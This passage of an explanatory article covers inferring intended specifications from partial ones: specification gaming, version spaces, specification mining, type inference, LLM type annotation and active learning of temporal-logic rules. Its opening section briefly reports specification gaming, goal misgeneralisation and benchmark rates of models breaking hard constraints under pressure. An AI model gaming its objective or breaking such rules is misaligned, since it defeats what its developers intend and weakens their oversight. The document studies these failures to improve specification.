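# Recovering the intended specification of a learned system from partial specifications

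## What is an intended specification, and what does it mean to recover one?

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, chatbots and the steering software of self-driving cars are examples. A specification states which behaviours are acceptable, or how good they are. People who build learned systems rarely write a full one. They supply some labelled examples, a few rules or a score to maximise, and leave the rest to training. Recovering the intended specification means inferring from these partial specifications what the builders wanted from the system as a whole.

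Compilers have done something similar for decades with type inference, which works out the type annotations a programmer left out, with strong guarantees. Whether similar guarantees can hold for goals depends on which goals we can distinguish using the evidence, and on whether that evidence reflects what people want.

### Intended, stated and actual

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. Its designer wants the mug moved to a new place within a certain time, without anything being broken. This is the intended specification, which Rudner and Toner call "ideal". The designer might give the robot a formula that rewards it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This formula is the stated specification (their "design specification"). What the robot does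 in operation is its actual behaviour. If it quickly put the mug in the right spot and kept well clear of other objects, it would get the highest score under the formula even if it cracked the mug in its grip.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing video game earned the most points by looping in a harbour instead of finishing the race, even though it repeatedly caught fire. A mismatch between stated and intended goals can also be much harder to notice. Amazon used the résumés of people it had already hired to train a tool to rate job applicants, so the stated goal was resemblance to past hires, while the intended goal was to find strong candidates. Rudner and Toner recount that engineers took several months to discover that the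 tool marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

Even a correct stated specification does not determine what a system will do. DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained on a correct specification keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Chatbots show the same gap between specification and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit, not as a claim about how the models behave today. Training can lag behind the document or teach something that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

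Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts and found that compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise. *BMMS* (2026) pressured models to break only the rules that the Model Spec marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o broke 41.5% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7%. Two models from Anthropic, which had no part in writing the Model Spec, broke 22.0% and 23.2%.

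All these figures compare behaviour with a text, which may itself fall short of what its writers want. There is a hint of this in Guo and Wolfe's grading. Their automated grader was more accurate when it had, in addition to the Model Spec, a short human-checked note on what compliance meant for each prompt. In theory, the Model Spec alone should have been enough.

### Narrowing down the candidates

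A partial specification is evidence that narrows down the intended specification but doesn't fully determine it. An annotation is a label that someone attaches to a part of the thing itself, like the heading "price in euros" on a spreadsheet column. An example is a single case with a verdict, as when someone drags a message into the spam folder. A demonstration is a recording of a whole run by someone assumed to be pursuing the intended goal or following the intended rules, such as a driving instructor driving a lap of the block. A formal fragment is an exact rule that covers part of the behaviour, such as "the alarm is on whenever nobody is home". Temporal logic is a notation for such rules about behaviour over time. Each kind of evidence narrows the specification only a little on its own. For example, dragging a message into the spam folder doesn't show which of its features made it spam.

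Every method of inferring the rest of a specification picks its answer from a candidate class, the set of specifications it can return. Suppose a delivery robot has to learn its owner's speed limit, and the candidates are the ten rules "speed at most k" for k = 10, 20, ..., 100 kilometres an hour. The owner accepts a run at 30, which eliminates the limits of 10 and 20, then rejects a run at 60, which eliminates 60 and everything above it. The limits that agree with all the evidence so far, 30, 40 and 50, make up the version space. Asking about 20 or 70 would not narrow it further, because all three limits allow 20 and forbid 70. If the robot asks about 40, "no" leaves only 30, and "yes" leaves 40 and 50, which one more question can separate. Starting from all ten candidates, the robot needs at most four well-chosen questions to identify the limit.

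The term comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which describes an algorithm that keeps track of every rule consistent with the positive and negative examples seen so far and never has to backtrack. Mitchell applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

A version space can be useful before it has shrunk to one member. A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects every incorrect behaviour. (Type soundness in programming languages is a different notion.) If the owner's real limit is 40, then "at most 50" is sound but incomplete, and "at most 30" is complete but unsound. The robot does not know the real limit, but as long as it is among the three remaining candidates, the lowest is certain to be complete and the highest is certain to be sound. A cautious robot can therefore keep to 30 until it learns more.

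Completeness is easy to misjudge. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) discusses a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri argues more generally that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's mind.

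A specification is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. If the robot's motor cannot exceed 50, no number of its own runs will distinguish a speed limit of 50 from a limit of 100. That is harmless until someone fits a faster motor. If the robot sees only runs that its owner accepted, it can never rule out the limit of 100, because that limit permits everything. But if we assume that every permitted speed eventually appears in the data, the robot can always guess the lowest limit consistent with the runs so far, and from some point on its guess will be right.

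So far the real rule has been one of the ten candidates, but it might instead depend on the weather, with a limit of 50 on dry roads and 30 in the rain. If the owner gives verdicts only on dry days, the evidence converges on "at most 50" without contradiction, and the robot will drive at 50 in the rain. If some verdicts come from wet days, the owner may accept 40 on a dry day and reject it on a wet one. No candidate fits both verdicts, so the version space is empty. This shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, since the owner could also have pressed the wrong button. A method that tolerates noise will treat the conflict as error and choose the limit that fits the most verdicts. More data will increase its confidence in that limit but can't lead it to the real rule, which isn't among the candidates.

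The remedy is a larger class, with one limit for dry roads and another for wet. This class has a hundred candidates and requires up to eight questions, where four were enough before. Someone also has to think of the weather and record it.

### Behaviour over time

Robots and software agents act over many steps, and researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the delivery robot, a state might include its position and speed, and the actions might be to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

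A reward function R gives a number to each step. The agent is meant to maximise the expected value of the total

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ...

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Doubling every reward changes no ranking of policies, so that is one of the differences that do not matter.

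A constraint is a condition that acceptable behaviour must never violate, whatever the reward, whereas a penalty can be outweighed. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for a late delivery and 5 points for each second above the speed limit. If ten seconds of speeding would get the parcel there on time, the best policy is to speed and lose 50 points. A constraint against speeding would rule that policy out. Someone who wants to recover a specification from behaviour therefore has to decide whether to look for a reward function, a constraint or both. As before, if the states leave out the weather, no reward function on those states can express a rule that depends on it.

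### Mining specifications from running programs

The idea of recovering specifications from behaviour comes partly from software engineering. Tools that check programs for errors need a formal statement of what counts as an error, and programmers have long been reluctant to write one. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) proposed extracting it from running programs. Their tool records the sequences of calls a program makes to a software library, called traces, and summarises the frequent patterns as an automaton, a diagram of states and the permitted moves between them. From runs of a network program, for example, it can extract the rule that a program opens a connection point, prepares it, accepts connections and then closes it.

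Ammons and his colleagues acknowledged that traces alone can establish little. If some of the traces may contain bugs, any set of traces is compatible with any notion of correctness, so there is no basis for choosing one. Assuming that every trace is correct and that every correct trace eventually appears was enough to recover the speed limit, but it is not enough for automata. E. Mark Gold had proved that no learner can identify every regular language (the sets of sequences that such automata describe) from correct examples alone, because any finite batch of examples from an infinite language also fits a finite one. Ammons and his colleagues therefore turned to probability and treated frequent behaviour as correct. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, states this as "Common behavior is correct behavior." Even then, their learning algorithm did not guarantee a good approximation.

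Their experiment shows what happens when the maxim fails. They traced programs for the X11 windowing system, looking for a rule about copying and pasting that the system's manual gives in English. Several of the programs broke the rule, and the miner could not find it when trained on all the traces. It succeeded after an expert inspected the programs one by one and excluded the offending traces. The final automaton, with six states and nine edges, matched the manual closely. Of five programs that violated the rule, two had bugs and three were using the mechanism for a legitimate purpose missing from the manual. The expert had to tell the bugs from the legitimate uses, because the traces did not contain enough information to do so.

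*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that looks for properties of a program's variables, such as "x is never zero". Its candidate class is a list of 75 kinds of property. Daikon checks these against the values in observed runs and reports those that always held and that a statistical test found unlikely to be due to chance. For a small program that implements a stack (a last-in, first-out store), it reported that the items on the stack are never null (empty references). The program does not require this, but the test runs never put a null item on the stack. Ernst and colleagues note that Daikon's findings reflect a mixture of the goal, the particular implementation and the inputs. For some Java programs, a separate checker could prove more than 95% of the properties Daikon reported. Such a proof rules out accidents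 of the test runs, but it cannot show that anybody wanted the property.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extends specification mining to neural networks. The method divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses labelled data to give each box a permitted range of outputs. Broad rules permit wrong behaviour, and very precise ones fail on new cases. Each rule comes with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. For example, if a rule's measured accuracy on 50,000 examples is 97%, its true accuracy is at least 96.45%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because examples outside a rule's box count as correct. A rule whose box holds 1% of the examples therefore scores at least 99%, even if it is wrong about every example in the box. Accuracy is also measured against the labels, including any that are wrong.

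A rule mined from a program's runs describes what the program does, including its bugs. Actual and intended behaviour can differ in this way throughout the subject, not just in software. Demonstrations record what a demonstrator did and preference labels record what a labeller picked, and these may not match what anyone intended.

Language models have not closed this gap either. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct version, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. The usual tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would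 have discarded the tests that exposed the fault. The faults were artificial, and the researchers kept only those that the libraries' own tests had missed, so the percentages may not carry over to everyday programming. In one case, the planted fault made a function crash when called with its default settings, and the model wrote a test that required the crash, so the test would fail once a programmer repaired the function.

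## How does a compiler fill in missing type annotations?

In some languages, a compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can work out every type in a program whose author wrote none of them. Type inference works from the program's text, and its conclusions hold for every run, whereas a rule mined from a program's runs depends on which runs someone recorded.

### Types and type checking

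A type is a kind of value. The number 3 has the type Int (a whole number), the text "cat" has the type String, and true and false have the type Bool. Most operations make sense only for some types. *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable* (Wells, 1999) gives the example of adding true to true, which types rule out as nonsense. A function also has a type, written with an arrow from the type it takes to the type it returns. For example, a function called length, which counts the letters in a text, has the type String → Int.

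Before a program runs, a type checker checks that every operation will receive the kind of value it needs. It accepts length("cat") + 1 and rejects length(3), much as a physics teacher can reject a formula that adds metres to seconds without plugging in numbers.

A type annotation states the type of one part of a program, as in "name: String". The type checker needs a type for every fragment, including those without names. In length("cat") + 1, the fragments include "cat", length, length("cat"), 1 and the whole sum. Wells adds that function types tend to grow very large, so writing out more than a tiny fraction of them would be unwieldy.

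### Inferring the type of a function

The classic method is Hindley–Milner inference. J. Roger Hindley published the central result in 1969, Robin Milner found an equivalent algorithm independently in 1978, and Luis Damas completed the proofs in 1982. The programming languages ML and Haskell build on it. It treats missing types as unknowns in a set of equations. Take this function:

twice f x = f (f x)

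It applies f to x and then applies f again to the result. If f adds 3 and x is 10, the answer is 16. The definition contains no annotations, so the algorithm begins by giving each part an unknown type:

- x has type p
- f has type q
- f x has type r
- f (f x) has type s

Next it collects equations. Whenever a program applies a function to something, the function must accept that type of thing, and what it returns must have the type of the whole expression. The definition applies f twice, which gives two equations:

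- q = p → r, because f takes x and returns f x
- q = r → s, because f takes f x and returns f (f x)

The last step is unification, which means finding replacements for the unknowns that make both sides of every equation identical. Both right-hand sides equal q, so p → r = r → s. Two function types are identical only if their inputs match and their outputs match, so p = r and r = s. All three are therefore the same unknown, which we can call a, and q is a → a. Since twice takes f, then x, and returns f (f x), its type is

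(a → a) → a → a

Nothing in the definition of twice determines a, so a stays in the inferred type as a type variable, and twice works with any type in its place. Once the compiler has finished with the definition, it replaces a with a fresh unknown each time the program uses twice, so one line can apply twice to numbers and the next to text. This flexibility is called polymorphism. Wells points out that without it, programmers would have to write a separate copy of even the identity function, which returns its input, for every type they use it on.

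Unification can also fail. In twice length "cat", the type of length, String → Int, would have to match a → a, so a would have to be both String and Int. The compiler correctly reports an error, because the second application would apply length to the number 3. A function that applies its input x to x itself fails for another reason. If x has type p and the result has type r, then p must equal p → r, which is impossible for a finite type because p would have to contain itself.

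### What the guarantees cover

Hindley–Milner inference has the principal type property, which means that any program with a valid type has a most general one, called its principal type. Every other valid type is an instance of the principal type. For example, the principal type of twice is (a → a) → a → a, and replacing a with Int gives another valid type, (Int → Int) → Int → Int. The algorithm always halts, and it either returns the principal type or reports that no valid type exists.

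The version space for twice contains infinitely many types, but all of them are instances of one, the principal type. The compiler can choose that type without asking the programmer for more information, because doing so never forbids a use that another valid type would have allowed. The delivery robot with three possible speed limits, by contrast, had to ask its owner another question or act cautiously.

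Type soundness concerns how programs run, not how a compiler infers types. In a type-sound language, a program that passes the type checker will never apply an operation to the wrong kind of value when it runs. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang et al., 2025) notes that researchers have proved this for the kind of type system that Haskell is based on. Soundness doesn't guarantee that a program will finish in a reasonable time, or at all, or that it will compute what the programmer wanted.

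A drawback of type soundness is that the checker rejects some programs that would run without trouble. *Solver-based Gradual Type Migration* (Phipps-Costin, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of code that uses the same input first as a number and then as a function. A conventional checker would reject this code even though it sits in a branch of the program that never runs. A type system can therefore have type soundness and still be unsound as a specification.

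The type (a → a) → a → a is also far from complete as a specification. A function that ignores f and returns x can have this type, and so can functions that apply f once or five times. If we let the compiler infer the types, it gives the function that ignores f the more general type b → a → a, since nothing restricts f, and the function that applies f once the more general type (a → b) → a → b. It would still accept (a → a) → a → a as an annotation for either function, because that type is an instance of both inferred types. The function that applies f five times has the same principal type as twice, so a programmer who wanted five applications and wrote two will get no warning.

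The type rules out a lot. Code that works for every possible a cannot inspect x or make up a new value of type a, so it can only apply f. In a language where functions always finish and do nothing except return a result, the functions of this type are exactly those that apply f a fixed number of times. The type is therefore a partial specification that leaves open only the number of applications, which could be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A single example would determine that number, because if f adds 1 and x is 0, the result is the number of applications.

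### Where full inference becomes impossible

The guarantees of Hindley–Milner inference depend partly on a restriction on its candidate class. Inside a function, each input must have one type throughout. For example, a function might take another function g and apply it to both 3 and "cat". Unification fails because the input of g would have to be both Int and String, even though the program would run without error if g were the identity function.

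System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds invented independently, removes this restriction. In System F, g can have the type "for every a, a → a", so the function has a valid type. Language designers wanted to combine this freedom with automatic inference, but for years nobody knew whether that was possible. Milner called the question one of the field's "embarrassing open problems".

Wells proved that type inference for System F is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can, for every program, halt and correctly report whether the program has a type. The proof first shows that an algorithm for checking whether a given program has a given type would also solve semi-unification, a problem related to unification that was already known to be undecidable. It then constructs pieces of program that force particular variables to have any chosen types. With these pieces, an algorithm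 that could tell whether a program has some type could also tell whether it has a given type, which Wells had already shown to be impossible.

A compiler could still search for types and give up after a while, but a program that one version accepts might then fail on another that gives up sooner. Wells concluded that no functional language would use System F with fully automatic inference.

Type inference can remain undecidable even when the programmer supplies some of the type information. *Partial polymorphic type inference is undecidable* (Boehm, 1985) proved this for a natural formal version of the problem.

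*Polymorphic Type Inference*, a 1988 announcement by Pfenning, distinguishes full inference from partial inference. In full inference, the compiler may insert type information anywhere. In partial inference, the programmer marks each missing piece of type information with an empty placeholder, and the compiler only has to fill the placeholders. The self-application x x has no type under Hindley–Milner and also fails in Pfenning's system, but x [ ] x succeeds there because the placeholder [ ] indicates that x is meant to be polymorphic.

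Pfenning showed that partial inference in the nth-order polymorphic lambda calculus is equivalent to nth-order unification. This calculus is a family of small languages whose second-order member is System F. In the equations for twice, each unknown stood for a type. In higher-order unification an unknown can also stand for a function, so there are many more ways to make two sides match. From the second order upwards the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm handles every case, and Pfenning (1993) proved that partial inference remains undecidable even in a very small fragment of the language. Higher-order unification is still often tractable in practice, and Pfenning's translation yielded a useful algorithm, which he published in full.

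### Annotating the hard places

Pierce and Turner (1998) instead asked which annotations programmers would most like to omit. They counted the uses of type inference in about 160,000 lines of ML written by several teams. Inference filled in the type for a particular use of a polymorphic function on at least one line in three, so requiring those annotations would be very tiresome. Named values inside functions appeared once every 12 lines. Functions defined inside other functions appeared only once every 66 lines in all but one of the programs, so requiring annotations there would add little work. Pierce and Turner thought a program's main functions were worth annotating anyway, because the annotations serve as documentation that the compiler checks.

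Their method infers a missing type only from neighbouring parts of the program. It also handles subtypes, where every value of one type also belongs to another, as every whole number is a real number. If x is a whole number and a program applies the identity function to it, the result could have type Int or Real, and the method picks Int, the more informative of the two.

Sometimes there is no best choice. Suppose a function takes no ordinary input and returns a function of type X → X, for any X the programmer chooses. A function of type Int → Int returns a whole number but accepts only whole numbers, while one of type Real → Real accepts any real number but may return one that isn't whole. Neither type is an instance or a subtype of the other, so if nothing in the nearby code favours one of them, inference fails and the programmer has to write the type. Pierce and Turner's method gives up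 completeness so that programmers can easily predict its results, and it reports an error instead of guessing.

### Programs with only some annotations

Gradual typing allows annotated and unannotated code in the same program. The unknown type, written ★, is consistent with every other type, so the type checker accepts a value of type ★ anywhere. The compiler then adds runtime checks. *Dynamic Type Inference for Gradual Hindley-Milner Typing* (Miyazaki, Sekiyama and Igarashi, 2018) gives the example of a function that adds 2 to an input of type ★. The type checker accepts both 3 and true. When the program runs, 3 gives 5, and true causes an error that identifies the failed check.

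Ronald Garcia and Matteo Cimini showed in 2015 that a gradually typed language can have principal types too. Their algorithm never fills an omitted annotation with the unknown type, ★, or with a type that contains it. If any ordinary types make the program valid, the algorithm finds an answer that covers all of them.

Miyazaki and his colleagues point out, though, that the compiler's choice among instances of the principal type can now change what the program does, which it cannot in ordinary Hindley–Milner typing. Suppose a program passes the identity function, with no annotation on its input, to code that treats it as ★ and applies it to 2. Every choice for the missing annotation passes the checker. If the compiler chooses Int, the program returns 2, but if it chooses Bool, the program stops with an error because 2 is not a truth value.

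Filling the gap with ★ would let this program run, but it would also hide mistakes, because some programs run only with ★ and would fail with any ordinary type. Miyazaki and colleagues therefore leave the gap open until the program runs, and the first value that reaches it determines the type. A program succeeds under this scheme exactly when some choice of ordinary types would have made it succeed.

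Type migration is the task of adding annotations to existing code that has few or none. Phipps-Costin and her colleagues show with small examples that its goals pull against each other:

- *Precision against compatibility.* One function computes 1 + f(x), but only when x is greater than zero. The precise annotation for f is "function from whole numbers to whole numbers". But some other part of the program may call the function with 0 for both f and x, which used to return 42 and now fails the type check.
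- *Precision against preserved behaviour.* A program applies the identity function to values of two different types. If a tool annotates its input as Int, the program still passes the checker, then stops with an error halfway through a run that used to succeed.

TypeWhich turns a program into logical constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver. It never introduces new errors into the code it annotates, and it lets the user choose between the most precise types and types that remain compatible with code elsewhere. On programs in Grift, a small gradually typed language, it reproduced every human-written annotation in all but one program. But the test programs were small, many were artificial, and TypeWhich doesn't support polymorphism or subtypes, so the result does not show that type migration is nearly solved for large projects. Even if it were, precision and compatibility would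 still conflict, because the code doesn't show which its owner cares about more.

### Types from language models

Python is the obvious place to try this at scale because its type annotations are optional and don't affect how a program runs. *Co-Evolution of Types and Dependencies* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 2,678 of 70,000 Python projects used them. Rule-based analysis can recover only some of the missing annotations. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (Oh, Pradel and Oh, 2026) stripped the annotations from 12 well-known projects, and its rule-based analysis alone correctly recovered 27% of them. When the analysis gave an answer, it was right about 95% of the time.

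A compiler disregards the names that programmers choose, but a language model can use them as evidence of intent that the program's logic does not contain. *TypyBench* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a function called greet, which inserts its input, called name, into the sentence "Hello, ...!". Python could insert a value of any type, but a human reader can tell that the input is supposed to be text. This evidence can also mislead. In one of the projects that Oh and colleagues studied, a model concluded that the location of a certificate file was text, as it usually is, although the code it was given passed a special Path object.

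To test how well models infer types without meaningful names, He and colleagues replaced every such name in 188 functions from Haskell's standard library with a meaningless label. The best of 64 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inferred 56% of the types correctly. The models of 2026 are much stronger, but a Hindley–Milner compiler would infer the same types whatever the names were.

A common design is to have a language model propose types and a type checker test them. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) fed the checker's error messages back to the model for up to ten rounds. With the better models, about 89% of 6,000 pieces of code eventually passed, but at most 70.5% of the types exactly matched the developers' own. Some annotations passed because they used Python's type Any, which, like ★, is consistent with everything. The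 models sometimes used Any when the code was unfamiliar.

Types also have to agree across a whole project. Dong and colleagues tested models on entire projects and found that the inferred types often resembled human-written ones but contradicted each other across files. Sun and colleagues' system, PyTIR, runs the type checker after each round of inference, tries to repair any conflicts, and writes `Any` where it finds no suitable type. It introduced 92.7% fewer type errors than earlier methods, though an average of 46 per project remained. *Typify* (2026) notes that annotations from language models can also vary from one run to the next, whereas its own rule-based inference always gives the same answer.

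The method in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces type rules while a model is still writing, by blocking any continuation from which the model could no longer reach a well-typed program. For example, if a function needs text and the model has just written the name of a number, the model has to go on to convert the number to text. In TypeScript, this cut compilation errors by more than half. The share of programs that did what the task required rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, both for new programs and for translations from other languages, which is consistent with how much of a program's behavior its types leave unspecified. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) calls this the most advanced method of its kind, but lists programmer-defined types among the features the method does not support.

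The most accurate results so far come from combining models with rule-based analysis. SALT, built by Oh and colleagues, first infers what types it can by rule. It then queries a model for the types of the functions that would determine the most other types, and feeds the answers back into the analysis. With GPT-5.5, it matched the developers' annotations 93% of the time, but that test covered only a tenth of the files and kept the annotations in the rest, which made it easier than starting with none. With no annotations to start from and three weaker models, SALT scored between 77% and 86%.

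Oh and colleagues also tested whether a type checker would have detected the mismatches. For about 71% of them, replacing SALT's type with Any removed no errors, so SALT's type had not caused any. Not all of these mismatches were mistakes, since a program can have several reasonable types. Python has no principal type to decide between them, and the developers sometimes wanted a different type from the one the code suggested.

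Most errors in SALT's rule-based part, 121 out of 169, were types narrower than the ones the developers had written. For one function that built and returned a list, the analysis inferred "list". The developers had written the broader type "sequence" so that they could later return something else without breaking other people's code. Another function drew tables and took a setting for the border style. Every call inside the project passed this setting as text, so the analysis inferred that it had to be text. But the function was also meant for programmers outside the project, whose code SALT did not analyse, and they could pass a style object instead.

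## Can rules about a system's behaviour over time be learned from labelled runs?

A type restricts the values a program handles, but not the order of events. Much of what people want from a robot or software agent concerns order, such as "collect the parcel before leaving" or "never recharge while wet". Engineers can state such rules exactly in temporal logic, and a program can learn them from runs labelled acceptable or unacceptable. Unlike a Hindley–Milner compiler, the learning program usually needs more information, because many rules fit the same runs and none is the obvious choice.

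### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic as a way of reasoning about programs in 1977. The version for finite runs describes traces, and a trace here lists what was true at each step of a run. A delivery robot with two events, pickup and deliver, might produce the trace "pickup; nothing; deliver". Besides "and", "or", "not" and "if", the logic has four main operators:

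- *next p*: there is a next step, and p is true at it
- *eventually p*: p is true now or at some later step
- *always p*: p is true now and at every later step
- *p until q*: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that

Operators can be nested. "Always (if pickup, then eventually deliver)" means that every pickup has a delivery at the same step or later, though one delivery can serve for several pickups. In a run that never ends, "always eventually deliver" means that the deliveries never stop, but in a finite run it means only that the robot delivers at the last step, because no later step remains. Details like this make formulas hard to get right, even for people who know exactly what they want.

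### Asking about runs on which the candidates disagree

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner for people who can recognise acceptable behaviour but can't write it as a formula. Some earlier learners asked the user to judge whether a proposed formula was correct and, if it wasn't, to construct a trace that proved it wrong. Someone who can do that could probably have written the formula. Roy and Huang's learner asks the user only to label traces and, if possible, to answer a question in ordinary language.

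Their example is a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery at some step after every pickup, with no other pickup in between:

always (if pickup, then next (not pickup until deliver))

The learner works as follows:

1. It lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far. This is the version space.
2. It takes the smallest of these formulas as its hypothesis and picks another as a rival.
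3. It searches for a trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent, and it discards the rival without asking the user anything.
4. If there is such a trace, the user labels it. The label refutes either the hypothesis or the rival. If it refutes the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
5. The learner removes every other formula that disagrees with the label, and picks a new rival. It stops when nothing left in the version space can be told apart from the hypothesis.

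For the first step, the learner builds large formulas out of smaller ones. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) used this technique in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* to learn rules that include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot eventually brings the coffee to the office".

The search in the third step tracks what each formula still requires from the rest of the trace. For example, if neither a nor b is true at the first step, "a until b" has already failed, while "eventually b" still only requires b at some later step. If b is true at the next step, the trace satisfies only "eventually b", so "nothing; b" is a trace worth asking about. The search tries shorter traces first, and if it finishes without finding a difference, the formulas are equivalent.

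In the robot example, the simulated user first accepted "pickup; deliver" and rejected a trace in which both events happened in the same step. At one point the learner's hypothesis was "always (if pickup, then eventually next deliver)", and the rival was the user's intended formula. The learner asked the user to label "pickup; pickup; deliver". The hypothesis accepts this trace because a delivery follows both pickups, but the user rejected it because the second pickup came before the first delivery. The learner then adopted the rival as its hypothesis, and no later label refuted it.

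This took 16 labels, including the first two, and would have taken 20 without a hint the user gave near the start. When asked whether something required was missing, the user answered that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The hint as a formula is "always (if pickup, then eventually deliver)", and the learner began with the formulas consistent with it.

A hint of this kind is a formal fragment of the intended specification. A correct hint accepts every trace the target accepts, but it usually also accepts some that the target rejects. This one, for example, accepts "pickup; pickup; deliver". The learner first considers only the formulas that reject every short trace the hint rejects.

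The general idea also applies outside temporal logic. For example, a programming tool can ask its user about a test case on which the possible readings of a request give different results.

### Three guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that if the target is among the candidates and the learner compares its hypothesis with every rival, the learner ends with a formula equivalent to the target. If there are N candidates that are not equivalent to each other, it needs at most N − 1 labels after the initial ones, because each label eliminates at least one group of equivalent formulas and never the group containing the target.

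With millions of candidates, the worst case of N − 1 labels is very large, but the learner used far fewer in Roy and Huang's experiments. For the largest targets, it generated about 4 million formulas and used 20.9 labels on average. Halving 4 million repeatedly until one is left takes about 22 steps, so a typical label removed roughly half of the remaining candidates.

The second guarantee is for a learner that can only show the user runs that are possible in a particular environment. Such a learner identifies the target only up to differences that show up in those runs. One test environment was a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and take them to their destination. The passenger can only get there by taxi, so the rules "eventually the passenger is at the destination" and "eventually the passenger is in the taxi, and after that at the destination" agree on every possible run,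 and no label can distinguish them. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, like the speed limit that the delivery robot's motor could not reach.

The third guarantee applies even if the learner has not compared every rival. It is a PAC guarantee, and it comes from testing the final formula on P new runs, drawn at random from a fixed source. Suppose the formula gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of the runs from this source. The probability that all P tests agree with it anyway is at most (1 − ε)^P, which is no more than e^(−εP). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

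ε = ln(1/δ) / P

If all P tests agree with the formula, we can conclude with confidence 1 − δ that its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so if 300 tests all agree, the error is at most about 1%.

An error of 1% is measured on random runs, though, and these can miss important mistakes. Roy and Huang also tried a faster version of the learner that compared the hypothesis with only three rivals in each round. In 135 of 320 runs in the environments, it stopped too early and returned a formula that was not equivalent to the target. When they tested these wrong formulas on random runs, 60 tests exposed only 3 of them and 300 tests exposed 21. The formulas that passed were wrong on at most 0.2% of random runs, so they met the PAC guarantee despite being wrong. An agent that takes random actions in a building rarely reaches situations where the difference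 matters, but an agent trained to satisfy the formula acts with a purpose and may well reach them.

### How well it works, and with what help

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, it could query any sequence of events ("free traces"). The other 16 belonged to four small simulated environments, where it could query only traces that were possible in the environment. Each test began with ten random traces. When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs, using an average of 6.2 further labels over free traces and 2.5 in the environments. In the environments, it also discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per run without requiring any labels from the user.

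These are very good numbers, but the teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula and never made a mistake. The learner deletes every formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label would permanently delete the target. A real user might also have no opinion yet about whether a pickup and a delivery can happen in the same step. If the learner uses free traces, the user may also have to label traces that could never happen.

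The learner's search limit was also set using the target's size, which is the number of events and operators in its formula. The learner searched formulas up to one size larger than the target. In practice, nobody would know the target's size. If the limit is too low, the target isn't among the candidates, and the first guarantee no longer applies. A higher limit takes more time and memory. A run with a limit of 8 took about 8 seconds, while one run with a limit of 9 generated 31 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The robot's rule has size 7, and none of the targets was larger.

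Correct hints saved about two labels per run. Wrong hints did no harm if the learner used them only to decide which rivals to compare first. But when it used them to narrow the candidate class, wrong hints of the kind in the robot example reduced its success over free traces from 100% to 58%. The learner widens its search again only if nothing in the narrowed class fits the labels, so a single wrong formula that fits them prevents it from widening. Roy and Huang also assumed that someone, or perhaps a language model, had translated each hint into a formula correctly.

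### Labels from success and failure

In a game, the outcome of a run can serve as its label, so a person doesn't have to label it. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) mined rules for FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling into a hole.

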